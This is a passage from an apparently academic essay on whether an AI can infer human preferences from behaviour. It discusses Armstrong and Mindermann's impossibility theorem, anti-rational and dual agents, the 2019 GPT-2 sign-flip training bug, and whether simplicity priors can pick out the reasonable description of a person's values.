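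Suppose the helper must either fill Ruth's cupboard with snacks or empty it. One of these is worth 1 to her and the other −1, but he doesn't know which. If he always fills it, his regret is 2 if she prefers it empty. If he tosses a coin, the result is worth 0 to her on average, when the better option is worth 1, so his expected regret is 1 whichever she prefers. This is half the worst possible regret, and the bound implies that no policy can guarantee less. Leaving the cupboard alone doesn't avoid the problem, because it is already either full or empty.

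The bound concerns the worst case, and a helper who thought some reward functions likelier than others might do much better on average. The difficulty is how he would learn this from behaviour. To update his beliefs about R when he sees π, he needs to know how probable π is given R, which is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. He therefore has to know in advance how common each planner is. Say he thinks it equally likely that the ache costs Ruth 3 and that it costs her nothing, and he knows that she is either short-sighted or fully rational. Then he sees her eat. If nine people in ten are short-sighted, he should put the chance that she doesn't mind the ache at about 53 per cent. If only one in ten is, he should put it at about 91 per cent. He can't work out that proportion by watching more people eat snacks unless he already knows what some of them want.

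### Whether the theorem proves too much

A natural objection is that Armstrong and Mindermann get their result by allowing any function to count as a planner. A function that turns a wish to harm people into forty years of nursing is hardly a way of pursuing that wish. The same reasoning would make medical diagnosis impossible, since for any disease and any symptoms, some function leads from one to the other. Everitt and colleagues call their own theorem "not surprising", because if every kind of fault is possible, the signal has no connection with the truth. An anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought its theorem added little to the earlier one, and urged them to emphasise their separate argument that a preference for simple explanations does not help. Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without studying any humans.

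Armstrong and Mindermann agree that the theorem is unsurprising and call its proof trivial, but they answer that anyone who excludes the strange planners is adding an assumption that does not come from the behaviour. They call such assumptions normative and compare the problem to David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. They accept that people regularly work out what others want, and often agree with each other. Since the theorem applies to human observers as well, they conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Gorman and Armstrong give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Most people would never think to state this, but a program that learns from behaviour would need to have it built in.

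The comparison with medicine supports this answer. Doctors can often identify a disease independently of its symptoms, for instance by finding the bacterium, so they can learn which symptoms it causes. An observer who sees only behaviour can't identify R independently of π, so they can't learn which planners people have.

It is less clear that all the added assumptions are normative. The claim that most people give little weight to tomorrow seems to be an ordinary psychological hypothesis, at least if preferences are real states of mind. Whether they are making a mistake is a normative question. The planner includes both the hypothesis and an answer to that question, so an observer could be right about Ruth's psychology and still disagree with someone else about her regret.

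### Identifying rewards when rationality is unknown

In practice researchers do restrict the planner, often with good results. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and report that it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Few would dispute the assumption that travellers want to reach their destinations and choose their routes fairly sensibly.

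Ruth's snacking is a harder case because whether it is rational depends on how impatient she is. Economists usually represent impatience by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward for each period of delay. If Ruth's discount factor is 0.3, tomorrow's ache counts as −0.9 today, so eating the snack is worth 0.1 overall and is rational. If it is 0.9, the ache counts as −2.7 and eating is a mistake. According to Rawat and Rust, economists who infer preferences from choices over time try to recover rewards, discount factors and beliefs about what actions lead to. They often treat the discount factor as known. Beliefs matter because Ruth may not realise that the snack causes the ache. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats the agent's picture of the world as unknown too, and examines which actions remain possible when its circumstances change.

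Some ambiguity remains even if we know the planner, the discount factor and the environment. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result for agents that choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best one. We can recover their rewards only up to a "state-dependent potential", which means roughly that we can add to the reward for reaching a state if we subtract the same amount, adjusted for discounting, from the reward for leaving it. For example, we could move Ruth's −3 from tomorrow's ache to today's snack, which turns +1 and −3 into −2 and 0. A planner that looks ahead treats the two reward functions alike because the totals are the same. But the short-sighted planner eats the snack under the first and refuses it under the second, so we can ignore this ambiguity only if we already know that the agent looks ahead.

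If we don't know how rational the agent is, we can sometimes reduce the uncertainty to a single number. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) studies games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Both players favour better moves, with a degree of randomness that depends on a "temperature". The probabilities depend only on the ratio of payoffs to temperature, so an observer can't tell a careful player with little at stake from a careless one with a lot at stake. For example, a player who gains 1 from the better of two moves at a temperature of 0.5 will choose it about 88 per cent of the time, as will one who gains 2 at a temperature of 1.

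Virk and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the overall size of the payoffs. They prove that an observer can then recover both payoffs and temperature, provided that the play isn't uniformly random and contains enough independent information about the payoffs. If the assumed size is wrong, the estimated temperature is wrong by the same factor, but the estimated relative importance of the payoffs is still correct. This ambiguity is much milder than the one Theorem 1 allows, because Virk and colleagues admit only one family of planners. They also require the temperature to be positive, which excludes players who favour worse moves.

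The data may not reveal when such restrictions are false. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy that gives every action some chance fits a standard model of this noisy kind under some reward function. If the agent does not choose in that way, the method still returns a reward function, but it may not be the agent's own. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) investigates how wrong an assumed planner can be before the inference fails. In *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues summarise the 2022 paper as showing that a wrong planner almost always leads to a wrong reward function. They also cite a 2023 result that in some settings a tiny error in the planner can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the rewards.

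Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid choosing a planner by assuming that the observer knows an upper limit on the regret of each person he watches. He keeps only the reward functions under which nobody exceeds their limit. If he knows that Ruth's regret is at most 1, he can discard the reward function on which the snack is worth +1 and the ache −3, because her regret under it is 2. If her limit is 2, he has to keep that function.

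Kim and colleagues prove that watching more people can only shrink the set of remaining reward functions. If the people behave differently enough from one another, the set can narrow towards the reward functions that make the ideal policy optimal, even if nobody's behaviour comes near the ideal. A constant reward function always stays in the set, since nobody has any regret under it, so they need further criteria to exclude it. The method also depends on the limits on regret being correct, and the observer can't work these out from behaviour because calculating anyone's regret requires knowing the reward function.

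Schwarzer and colleagues train a model on behaviour paired with the rewards that the person or program was pursuing, and the model then predicts rewards from new behaviour. They prove that with enough data its predictions approach the best that anyone could make from the behaviour, however poor that behaviour is, so long as the new cases come from the same source as the training examples. This works well for robot tasks, where the experimenters set the goal. To use it on Ruth, we would need other people who eat snacks the way she does, and we would already have to know how much each of them minds the ache. We could ask them, but we would have to assume that people are better at reporting what they want than at acting on it.

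## The anti-rational agent and the agent with the opposite utility function

By Theorem 1, every agent has endless alternative descriptions, but most of them need an absurd planner, such as one that produces forty years of nursing regardless of what the nurse wants. One alternative is harder to dismiss because it keeps all the intelligence that the usual description ascribes to the agent and reverses only two signs, as the programmer did with the chess program.

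### Negating the goal and the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner p by

(−p)(R) = p(−R).

Given a goal, −p does whatever p would do if given the opposite goal. If p is fully rational and R rewards winning at chess, −p does whatever p would do to lose. If p is short-sighted, −p always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Now we take any decomposition (p, R) of a policy π and negate both parts:

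(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

So (−p, −R), the negated pair of (p, R), is also a decomposition of π. Every decomposition has a negated pair. For example, a commuter who runs for her train may want to be at work on time and know how to manage it, or she may want to be late and have a planner that, for any goal, produces the behaviour that best achieves the opposite. Nothing she does in any circumstances would be evidence for one description over the other. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* lists "always fully anti-rational all the time" among the simplest explanations of human behaviour, because negating a pair adds little complexity.

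The two descriptions disagree about how well the agent is doing. The calculation that Everitt and colleagues used to limit what a helper can guarantee applies here too. If m is the lowest total that any policy could earn under R, then

Regret(π, −R) = V(π, R) − m.

The agent's regret under the negated goal is the amount by which its result beats the worst possible result under the original goal. Its regrets under the two goals therefore add up to the difference between the best and worst possible results. For example, if an agent can earn between 0 and 10 points in a maze and earns 7, its regret is 3 if its goal is to maximise points and 7 if its goal is to minimise them.

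Ruth's snack shows what happens when the original planner has a bias. On the short-sighted description, her regret was 2, the largest possible, because eating is the worst she could do. In the negated pair, the snack is worth −1 instead of +1, the ache is worth +3 instead of −3, and her planner picks whatever is worst today. Eating is worse today than skipping (−1 against 0), so she eats. Her total is +2, the most she could get, so her regret is 0. Eating now counts as a success, because on this description Ruth dislikes snacks but enjoys stomach aches, and gets them by always doing the least pleasant thing available, so a helper who accepted the description would buy her more snacks.

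So negating a planner doesn't always produce an anti-rational one. It does so only if the original was fully rational. The vacuum cleaner that circles a chair leg is a case of this kind, since we described it as a perfect maximiser of its own reward function. In the negated pair it gets −1 for everything it does and would get 0 for anything else, so it makes every mistake open to it and its regret grows by 1 at each step. (A footnote by Armstrong and Mindermann gives this figure as −1, but regret as they define it cannot be negative.)

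### Different ways to do badly

People might call an agent anti-rational for largely unrelated reasons. We can distinguish these agents by their behaviour if we hold the utility function fixed. Let U assign +1 to a snack and −3 to a stomach ache. We offer each agent a snack in three situations: as usual, with a pill that prevents the ache, and with an ache that comes at once.

| Agent | Ache comes tomorrow | Pill prevents the ache | Ache comes at once |
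|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises U | skips | eats | skips |
| Minimises U | eats | skips | eats |
| Maximises −U | eats | skips | eats |
| Maximises U, considering only today | eats | eats | skips |
| Minimises U, considering only today | skips | skips | eats |
| Ignores U and always eats | eats | eats | eats |
| Tosses a coin | eats half the time | eats half the time | eats half the time |

The minimiser of U and the maximiser of −U match in every column, and would match in any column we added, because minimising U is the same as maximising −U. All the other agents differ in at least one column. For example, when the ache comes tomorrow, the minimiser and the short-sighted maximiser both eat, but the minimiser eats to get the ache and the short-sighted maximiser eats despite it. We can tell them apart by how they respond to the pill.

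An experimenter can therefore distinguish perversity from bias if they already know U, but not otherwise, because "maximises U, considering only today" and "minimises −U, considering only today" would fill in the row in exactly the same way.

The agent that tosses a coin has an average regret of 1 in the usual situation, halfway between the best and the worst, so it is as bad at minimising U as at maximising it. The agent that always eats has no distinct opposite, because its planner p returns the same policy for every reward function, which makes −p and p the same planner.

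In the usual situation, the short-sighted minimiser skips the snack, which is the best thing to do under U. It is trying to reach the worst outcome, but fails because that outcome comes one day after its planning horizon ends.

### The skill needed to do the worst

An agent that reliably gets the worst outcome can't be ignorant. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) points out that answering every question wrong on a true-false test is as hard as answering every question right. Someone who guesses on twenty questions has about one chance in a million of getting them all wrong, so a score of zero is excellent evidence that the candidate knows the answers. The paper quotes Socrates making the same point about lying. An ignorant person who wants to say false things will often tell the truth by accident, whereas someone who knows the truth can lie every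 time.

The symmetry depends on the task. If each question has four possible answers, a guesser has about one chance in 300 of getting all twenty wrong, and a candidate who wants to fail needs to recognise only one wrong answer per question. Almost anybody can lose a game of chess to an opponent who is trying to win, but losing is much harder when the opponent is also trying to lose. In general, the minimiser needs enough knowledge and foresight to find the worst outcome and reach it. Judged by regret, it is further from the ideal than the coin-tosser, though its abilities may be much like the rational agent's and nothing like the coin-tosser's.

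An agent that reverses its beliefs as well as its choices can end up behaving sensibly. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, and a correct guess pays 1. Boris swaps the probabilities of heads and tails, so he expects a bet on heads to pay 0.1 and a bet on tails to pay 0.9. He also picks whichever bet he expects to pay less, so he bets on heads, as a rational person would.

His two faults cancel out, as the two signs do in a negated pair, but only because the stakes are equal. Suppose the next coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and a correct guess pays 1 for heads and 2 for tails. The bets are really worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so a rational person picks tails. Boris values them at 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and picks heads because it looks worse. At these stakes he makes the rational bet only when the probability of heads is above two thirds or below one third.

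Negating a utility function reverses its ranking of every gamble, so an agent that then chooses the lowest-ranked gamble makes the same choices as one that maximises the original function. Swapping the probabilities reverses the ranking only when the payoffs are equal. If Boris bets on a race between three horses, it isn't clear what swapping would mean. He could subtract each horse's probability from 1, but the results would add up to 2 instead of 1.

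### Reversing only some of the choices

The two signs also don't cancel if we reverse only some of an agent's decisions. Suppose an agent can go left and then choose between 10 and 0, or go right and then choose between 4 and 3. A maximiser goes left and takes 10, while a consistent minimiser also goes left but takes 0.

An agent might minimise utility at the moment of choice but expect to maximise it later. It predicts that going left would lead to 10 and going right would lead to 4, so it goes right. When it reaches the second choice, it minimises again and takes 3. Yet if we had offered it 0 or 3 directly, it would have taken 0. The agent fails by its own standard because it wrongly predicted its own later choice.

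If the agent really does maximise at the second step, its prediction is correct and it ends up with 4, which is neither the best nor the worst outcome. An agent that maximises now but expects to minimise later also goes right, because it predicts 0 on the left and 3 on the right. When it gets there it takes 4, and so misses the 10.

The chess program needed the same care. If its programmer had not reversed the opponent's half of the search, the program would have chosen moves as if its opponent were helping it win, and would have fallen into traps.

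Armstrong and Mindermann's definition of −p avoids these difficulties because it negates the reward function before the planner uses it. Every later step, including the planner's predictions of its own choices, then uses the negated rewards. On this definition, anti-rationality is a property of a whole way of choosing, so a single choice, such as ordering the worst dish on the menu, can be bad but not anti-rational. To call someone anti-rational only on Tuesdays, we would also have to say what he expects on Tuesday to do on Wednesday.

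### One machine, two descriptions

Veedrac, the commenter who devised the two chess programs, used them to question whether the difference between rationality and anti-rationality exists in the agent. The argument relies on how standard computers store fractional numbers, as a sign bit (0 for plus, 1 for minus) followed by the number's size. If the original program scores its best move 0.6 and the edited program scores the same move −0.6, the two stored scores differ only in the sign bit.

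Veedrac then imagines a machine with the opposite convention, on which 0 stands for minus and 1 for plus. This machine stores the edited program's −0.6 as a 0 followed by the pattern for 0.6, which is how the standard machine stored the original program's 0.6. The circuit that finds the lowest number on the new machine is the same circuit that finds the highest on the old one, so the two programs activate the same wires in the same order. Whether an engineer would say that the machine is maximising or minimising its score depends on which machine's manual they have.

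Veedrac concluded that the distinction is a feature of our models of the machine. This seems right for the two chess programs, because the two descriptions differ only in how they label a single physical process. But the argument doesn't show that competence is always a matter of labelling, since a program that loses at chess does not activate the same wires as one that wins. Veedrac suspected that the argument also covers planners that ignore their reward function. This is doubtful, because a program that searches through positions is physically different from one that reads its moves from a long list, even if both make the same moves.

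A reply, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, argued that people's preferences are interpretations too, and that they feel like facts only because humans instinctively interpret each other in much the same way.

Veedrac would not go that far, and compared preferences to temperature. A temperature scale can give hotter things higher or lower numbers. Anders Celsius's original scale ran from 0 at water's boiling point to 100 at its freezing point, so somebody who maximised the number on it would make things colder. The choice of scale doesn't change which of two things is hotter. In the same way, Veedrac argued, we may be free to choose the sign of a person's reward function, but it is still a fact that she would prefer a happy life to a life of agony.

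This comparison is good if people have something that corresponds to heat, a feature that determines what they like independently of the numbers we assign and of what they pursue. Veedrac thought that feelings do this, but whether anyone could steadily pursue what feels worst to them is a separate question. A chess program has no feelings that we know of, so the sign of its utility function is meaningful only if something outside the program determines it.

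### When the reward comes from outside

A chess program calculates its own scores, so nobody else needs to know whether higher scores are better or worse. Many learning programs instead receive a reward from their environment after each action. For these programs, a single change of sign alters what they do.

Suppose a program has ten turns at two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 1, and the right lever always gives −1. The program tries each lever once and then sticks with the one that gave more, so its total reward is 1 − 1 + 8 = 8. Now suppose we change the program so that it registers each reward with the opposite sign. It still tries each lever once, but then it sticks with the right one, so its total actual reward is 1 − 1 − 8 = −8.

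Alexander and Hutter call the second program the dual of the first. They write an agent as a rule π that gives the probability of each action a after a history h of observations, rewards and actions. If h̄ is the same history with the sign of every reward reversed, the dual agent π̄ is

π̄(a | h) = π(a | h̄).

Given any reward, the dual does what the original would do with the opposite reward, so it corresponds to −p. The behaviour changes because we have negated the planner but not the reward.

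An environment μ also has a dual, μ̄, which pays out the same rewards with their signs reversed. If V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, then

V(π̄, μ) = −V(π, μ̄).

The dual's result in an environment is thus the negative of the original's result in the mirror image of that environment, but not necessarily of its result in the same environment. For example, if both levers give 1, both agents get 10 whichever levers they pull. To compare the two agents fairly, we have to look at many environments and give each the same weight as its mirror image.

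Alexander and Hutter do this with a measure of intelligence that Hutter and Shane Legg had proposed in 2007. It is a weighted sum of an agent's results in every computable environment that meets certain conditions:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments count for more. Legg and Hutter allowed only rewards between 0 and 1, so no agent could score below zero. Alexander and Hutter allow rewards down to −1. They prove that if the programming language describes every environment as briefly as its mirror image, then Υ(π̄) = −Υ(π), so an agent that is good at getting rewards has a dual with negative intelligence.

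The condition on the language is essential but easy to meet. Alexander and Hutter construct a suitable language by making every program begin with one of two keywords, which determine whether its rewards keep their usual sign or are reversed. Changing the keyword turns an environment into its mirror image without lengthening the program. In a language without this symmetry, an environment that gave every agent a reward of 1 could have so much weight that even the most perverse agent would get a positive score.

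An agent that ignores rewards scores exactly 0 on the symmetric measure, because it is its own dual. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, call any agent with π̄ = π self-dual, and some self-dual agents respond strongly to rewards. One example is a program that tries both levers and then sticks with whichever gave the larger reward or punishment. Reversing the sign of every reward and punishment would not change its choices.

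Another example is an agent that tosses a coin once, before it starts, and then behaves as π throughout or as π̄ throughout. Alexander and colleagues prove that its score is the average of the scores of π and π̄. A measure that gives 0 to every self-dual agent must therefore give π and π̄ opposite scores. In our lever example, this agent earns either 8 or −8. Its intelligence is still 0, the same as that of an agent that always pulls the left lever, so an agent can score 0 despite having a lot of ability.

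Alexander and Hutter also consider measuring intelligence by the absolute value of Υ, which would give an agent and its dual the same score. We might assume that an agent that reliably collects punishments wants them. They don't choose between the two measures, since Υ measures performance and its absolute value measures the ability to reach extremes in either direction. If we knew that an agent's intelligence was negative, we could make the agent useful by reversing its rewards. But Alexander and Hutter describe a symmetric language in which no program could determine the sign of every agent's intelligence from a description of the agent.

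An external signal therefore fixes the sign of the agent's performance, because everyone can see which lever is rewarded, but it doesn't fix the sign of what the agent wants. Alexander and Hutter themselves imagine a parallel universe in which researchers treat lower numbers as better rewards, and they consider that convention no less valid than ours.

### The sign error of 2019

Researchers at OpenAI once built something like a dual agent by accident. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were training a version of GPT-2, an early language model, to continue excerpts from books in a positive tone. They showed people four continuations at a time and asked them to pick the best. From these choices they trained a reward model, r, to predict which text people would prefer. They then trained the language model to maximise

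r(x, y) − k log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)),

where x is the excerpt, y is the continuation, ρ is the language model before this training, π is the model in training, and k is a positive number. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the original model. It keeps the text readable, since a model that cared only about r could end up writing nonsense that happened to score well.

While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. If that had been all, the model would have been maximising

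−r(x, y) + k log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)).

It would have gained by drifting as far as possible from natural language, and Ziegler and colleagues note that the usual result is incoherent text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The penalty had now changed sign twice, so it worked as intended, and the model was maximising

−r(x, y) − k log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)).

The model learned to write fluent text that people would hate. The instructions had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, and the model soon produced only those, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time and found out only after training finished. They described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output", and suggested giving raters a way to stop the training, like the cord that workers can pull in a Toyota factory.

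We can describe this system as minimising people's approval or as maximising their disapproval, and its outputs fit both descriptions equally well. Which one seems natural depends on where we draw the boundary of the agent. If the agent includes the faulty code, people's ratings are its external reward signal, and it is the dual of the system that the researchers meant to build. If the agent is only the training algorithm, it competently increased the number it received, and the fault lay in that number. An engineer would probably prefer this second description because it shows that the number needed fixing, not the algorithm.

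To produce the text that people liked least, the system needed an accurate model of their tastes, much as the candidate who scores zero on the true-false test needs to know the answers. An ordinary training failure would have produced dull or garbled text, so it would be wrong to describe the system as trying to please people and failing through incompetence.

The bug also differs from the partial reversals that sent an agent to 3 when it would have preferred 0. Those agents reversed their choices at one time but expected not to at another, so their plans were inconsistent. Reversing one term of a sum, as the bug did, gives another utility function, which an agent can pursue consistently. An exact minimiser of the researchers' full objective would have written gibberish, and readers would probably have thought it was merely broken.

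## Whether simplicity picks out the right description

No behaviour can show that a commuter wants to catch her train rather than miss it, since the negated pair, in which a perverse planner wants to miss it, predicts every step she takes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't settle the question by preferring the simplest theory, as scientists usually do when several fit the same data. "She wants to catch the train" sounds much simpler than the perverse story, but on their account the two are about equally simple, and a story in which she has no goals at all is probably simpler than either.

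### Measuring simplicity

The usual formal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A string of a million digits that alternates between 0 and 1 has low complexity, because one line of code can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than listing every toss. We write K(x) for the complexity of x in bits. To use complexity in inference, we give each hypothesis a starting probability that halves with every extra bit, so a hypothesis that takes ten more bits to state starts out about a thousand times less likely.

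A preference for simplicity usually makes inference possible despite the "no free lunch" theorems of computer science, which show that no method of learning beats any other if every possibility is equally likely. Suppose we have seen the digits 0101010101. If all continuations are equally likely, the next digit is as likely to be 1 as 0, and we have learned nothing from the first ten. If shorter programs are more likely, 0 is a much better bet, because "repeat 01" is shorter than a program that follows the pattern for ten digits and then breaks it. Theorem 1 is also a no-free-lunch result, so we might expect a preference for simplicity to help there too.

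### Theories that never disagree

In the case of the digits, the next one would show whether the simpler hypothesis was right. Rival decompositions never face such a test. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares them to general relativity and a joke alternative, in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. By Bayes' rule, for any theories A and B and any evidence E,

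P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E | A) / P(E | B).

If A and B always make the same predictions, the last fraction is 1 and the evidence doesn't change their relative probability. Someone who starts out thinking Einstein's theory is a million times more likely than the angels will still think so after any observation.

Physicists can calculate an orbit equally well from either theory, so they needn't choose between them, though one commenter pointed out that the difference might still matter to somebody who cared about angels. With preferences the choice matters a great deal, because a helper acts on them. Another commenter gave the example of someone who drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. Perhaps he would rather not drink coffee but can't wake up without it. Or perhaps he really wants heroin, since he would behave like someone who wanted it once he had tried it, and his abstinence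 is the mistake. With suitable planners, both descriptions fit everything he does, but a helper would act very differently depending on which one it accepted. If evidence can't change the odds between them, which one we favour depends on the odds we start with.

### Turning one description into another

Take any decomposition (p, R) of a person's policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to turn it into other decompositions in a few easy steps:

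- Run p on R to get π. Replace p with a planner that returns π for every reward function, and replace R with a reward function that is 0 everywhere. The person now has no preferences.
- Run p on R to get π. Replace R with a reward function like the circling vacuum cleaner's, which rewards only what π does, and replace p with the short-sighted planner. The person is now fully rational.
- Do the same again, and then negate both parts. The person is now fully anti-rational.

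Armstrong and Mindermann call these three results degenerate. A fourth recipe produces the negated pair by negating p and R directly.

Each recipe adds fixed instructions to a program that outputs (p, R). In most programming languages these instructions are short, since negation takes a minus sign and finding the best action takes a loop that compares each reward with the best so far. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if no recipe ever adds more than c bits to the complexity of a pair.

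Their Proposition 7 is that, in a c-reasonable language, each degenerate pair is at most c bits more complex than the simplest decomposition of π. To prove it, we apply the recipes to the simplest decomposition, which adds at most c bits. If the simplest decomposition takes 1,000,000,000 bits and c is 1,000, no degenerate pair takes more than 1,000,001,000 bits. Proposition 8 is that a decomposition and its negated pair differ in complexity by at most c bits. The negated pair is at most c bits more complex than the original because the negation recipe adds no more than that. Negating twice restores the original, so the same bound holds in the other direction.

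A description on which something has no goal can be almost as short as one that ascribes a goal to it, however much the goal helps us to compress its behaviour. A list of one chess move for every legal position would be too long to write down, whereas the rules, the aim of winning and a search procedure fit on a few pages. But the complexity of the list is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and that program may well be the search. "It wants nothing, and plays whatever this search would choose" is therefore almost as short as "It wants to win, and uses this search".

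*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* contains an earlier, shorter version of Armstrong's proof and a simple example. A machine keeps pressing its left button until somebody presses a switch, then keeps pressing its right button until somebody presses the switch again, and so on. It may want to press the left button, in which case the switch works like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the right button, in which case the switch frees it from something like tiresome social obligations. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys pressing, in which case it is always rational. The clause about the switch belongs to the reward function in the last description and to the planner in the other two. Moving the clause barely changes the length of the whole description. A commenter objected that you might as well ask what a retractable pen wants. The objection is fair for this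 machine, but the proof works for any policy, including a human one.

Proposition 8 is slightly weaker than it sounds, because a small difference in complexity can make a large difference in probability. If the negated pair takes ten more bits than the original, our starting odds against it are about a thousand to one. But this advantage comes from the language, not from anything about the person. In a language whose programs record costs instead of rewards, the original pair would need the minus signs, and the negated pair would have the advantage. We could also remove the advantage with a pair of opening keywords, as Alexander and Hutter did for environments.

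### Whether the reasonable description is complex

The argument so far shows that simplicity can't single out the decomposition we want. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that simplicity counts against it, because the decomposition people would find reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. This is their Conjecture 9, which they do not claim to prove. By "reasonable" they mean compatible with human judgements about rationality. They point out that anyone who could define this formally would probably have solved the whole problem, so their evidence is qualitative.

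A reasonable decomposition must contain a lot of detail. In an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. To decompose this behaviour, we would need to do more than name it anchoring bias. We would also need to say how strong the bias is, why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and which people are most susceptible. This makes a reasonable decomposition long, but not necessarily longer than a degenerate one. The policy π already includes what each person would pay after seeing each number, so the degenerate pairs contain the same information. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that they need to find something in the reasonable decomposition that isn't in π.

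People disagree about what is rational. The psychologist Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the independence axiom. Their subjects disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions in a survey can also affect what people say about their own values. If people can judge the same policy differently, any particular decomposition of it must contain information about whoever made the judgement.

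This is better evidence, but we can't infer from it how much extra information there is. Picking one decomposition from a list of a million takes only 20 bits, which could easily be less than c. The extra complexity is large only if judgements vary in very many independent ways, or if generating the list of sensible candidates takes a long program. I find the second possibility believable, but disagreement between judges is not much evidence for it. Some of the disagreement may also be ordinary error. People who change their minds about the Allais paradox might be learning from a mistake, as they do when someone corrects their arithmetic.

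Armstrong and Mindermann's remaining evidence is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one. They call this failure indicative but not a proof. It seems to me rather weak evidence about Kolmogorov complexity in particular, because short programs can be very hard to find. For example, the digits of the square root of 2 look random if you don't know their source, but a few lines of code can generate them.

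The conjecture is plausible but unproven, and the case against simplicity depends little on it. If the conjecture is false, the reasonable decomposition is about as simple as the degenerate ones, so we still need some other reason to choose it.

### Changing the measure

Complexity depends on the programming language, so we might try to get better results by designing a language in which the single character 0 stands for the reasonable decomposition and every other decomposition takes at least a million characters. The complexities that any two languages assign differ by at most a fixed constant, but we can make that constant as large as we like by our choice of languages. Armstrong and Mindermann's results don't apply to the special language unless c is enormous, since negating the pair that 0 stands for would add almost a million characters. They have no general definition of a reasonable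 language that would rule it out, and they describe the lack of one as a long-standing problem. But the language's designer would already need to know the reasonable decomposition, so the language couldn't help anyone discover it.

Another suggestion is to count computing time as well as program length. The fully rational degenerate pair looks inefficient by this standard. If a chess position has thirty legal moves, the short-sighted planner has to calculate the reward for each, which means running π thirty times instead of once. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider one measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program length, and another that adds the running time itself. Multiplying the running time by thirty adds only about 5 bits to the first measure but could add a vast amount to the second.

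They answer by letting the planner read the source code of the reward function. If the code has the form "give 1 for the action that π would take, and 0 otherwise", the planner skips the comparison and runs π once. It still returns the same policy for every reward function, but now takes little more time than π does. The description in which the person has no preferences doesn't need this shortcut, because its planner never uses the rewards.

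Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, since one of the two is already trivial in every degenerate pair. We could instead require the two parts to be about equally complex. This would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them. For example, we could describe a man as an automaton without preferences in half of all situations, and as a perfectly rational agent who wants to do whatever he does in the other half. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that most proposals of this sort are motivated more by a wish to escape the theorem than by a principled view of planners and rewards. That is a little harsh, since wanting to escape a bad conclusion can be a good reason to look for new principles, but the mixtures do show that equal complexity is not the right principle.

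### Mountains and maps

Veedrac accepted that a decomposition and its negated pair are about equally complex, but objected in *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* that this is a fact about descriptions. A program that searches a height map of a mountain for low ground is about as complex as one that searches for high ground on the same map with all the heights reversed. But on a real mountain, a ball will roll downhill without any help, whereas the alternative would require an upside-down copy of the mountain and something to climb it. Veedrac thought people might be similar. A brain that competently seeks good feelings might be physically much simpler than one that seeks bad feelings so ineptly that it ends up with good ones.

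In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, where he treats preferences as interpretations, Armstrong replied that one interpretation only feels simpler. People understand each other through an evolved capacity for empathy, which makes certain explanations effortless. Humans find "Thor is angry" an easy explanation of thunder, but a program that used it would need a model of anger, which is far more complex than the equations of electromagnetism. Armstrong argued that a being without human empathy would find "everyone is fully rational" a simpler account of human behaviour than ours.

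This explanation of the intuition is convincing, and it fits what we know about languages, since a human brain is rather like a programming language in which reasonable decompositions happen to be short. It is less clear that Armstrong answered the objection. Veedrac agreed that preferences belong to the map, but was making a claim about the machinery that produces feelings. The claim holds only if good and bad feelings differ physically in a way that makes good ones easier to pursue. Veedrac thought there must be some reason no species evolved to maximise its own misery, but could not say what it was. If there is one, we will learn it by studying feelings rather than by measuring the length of descriptions of behaviour.

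### Fixing competence first

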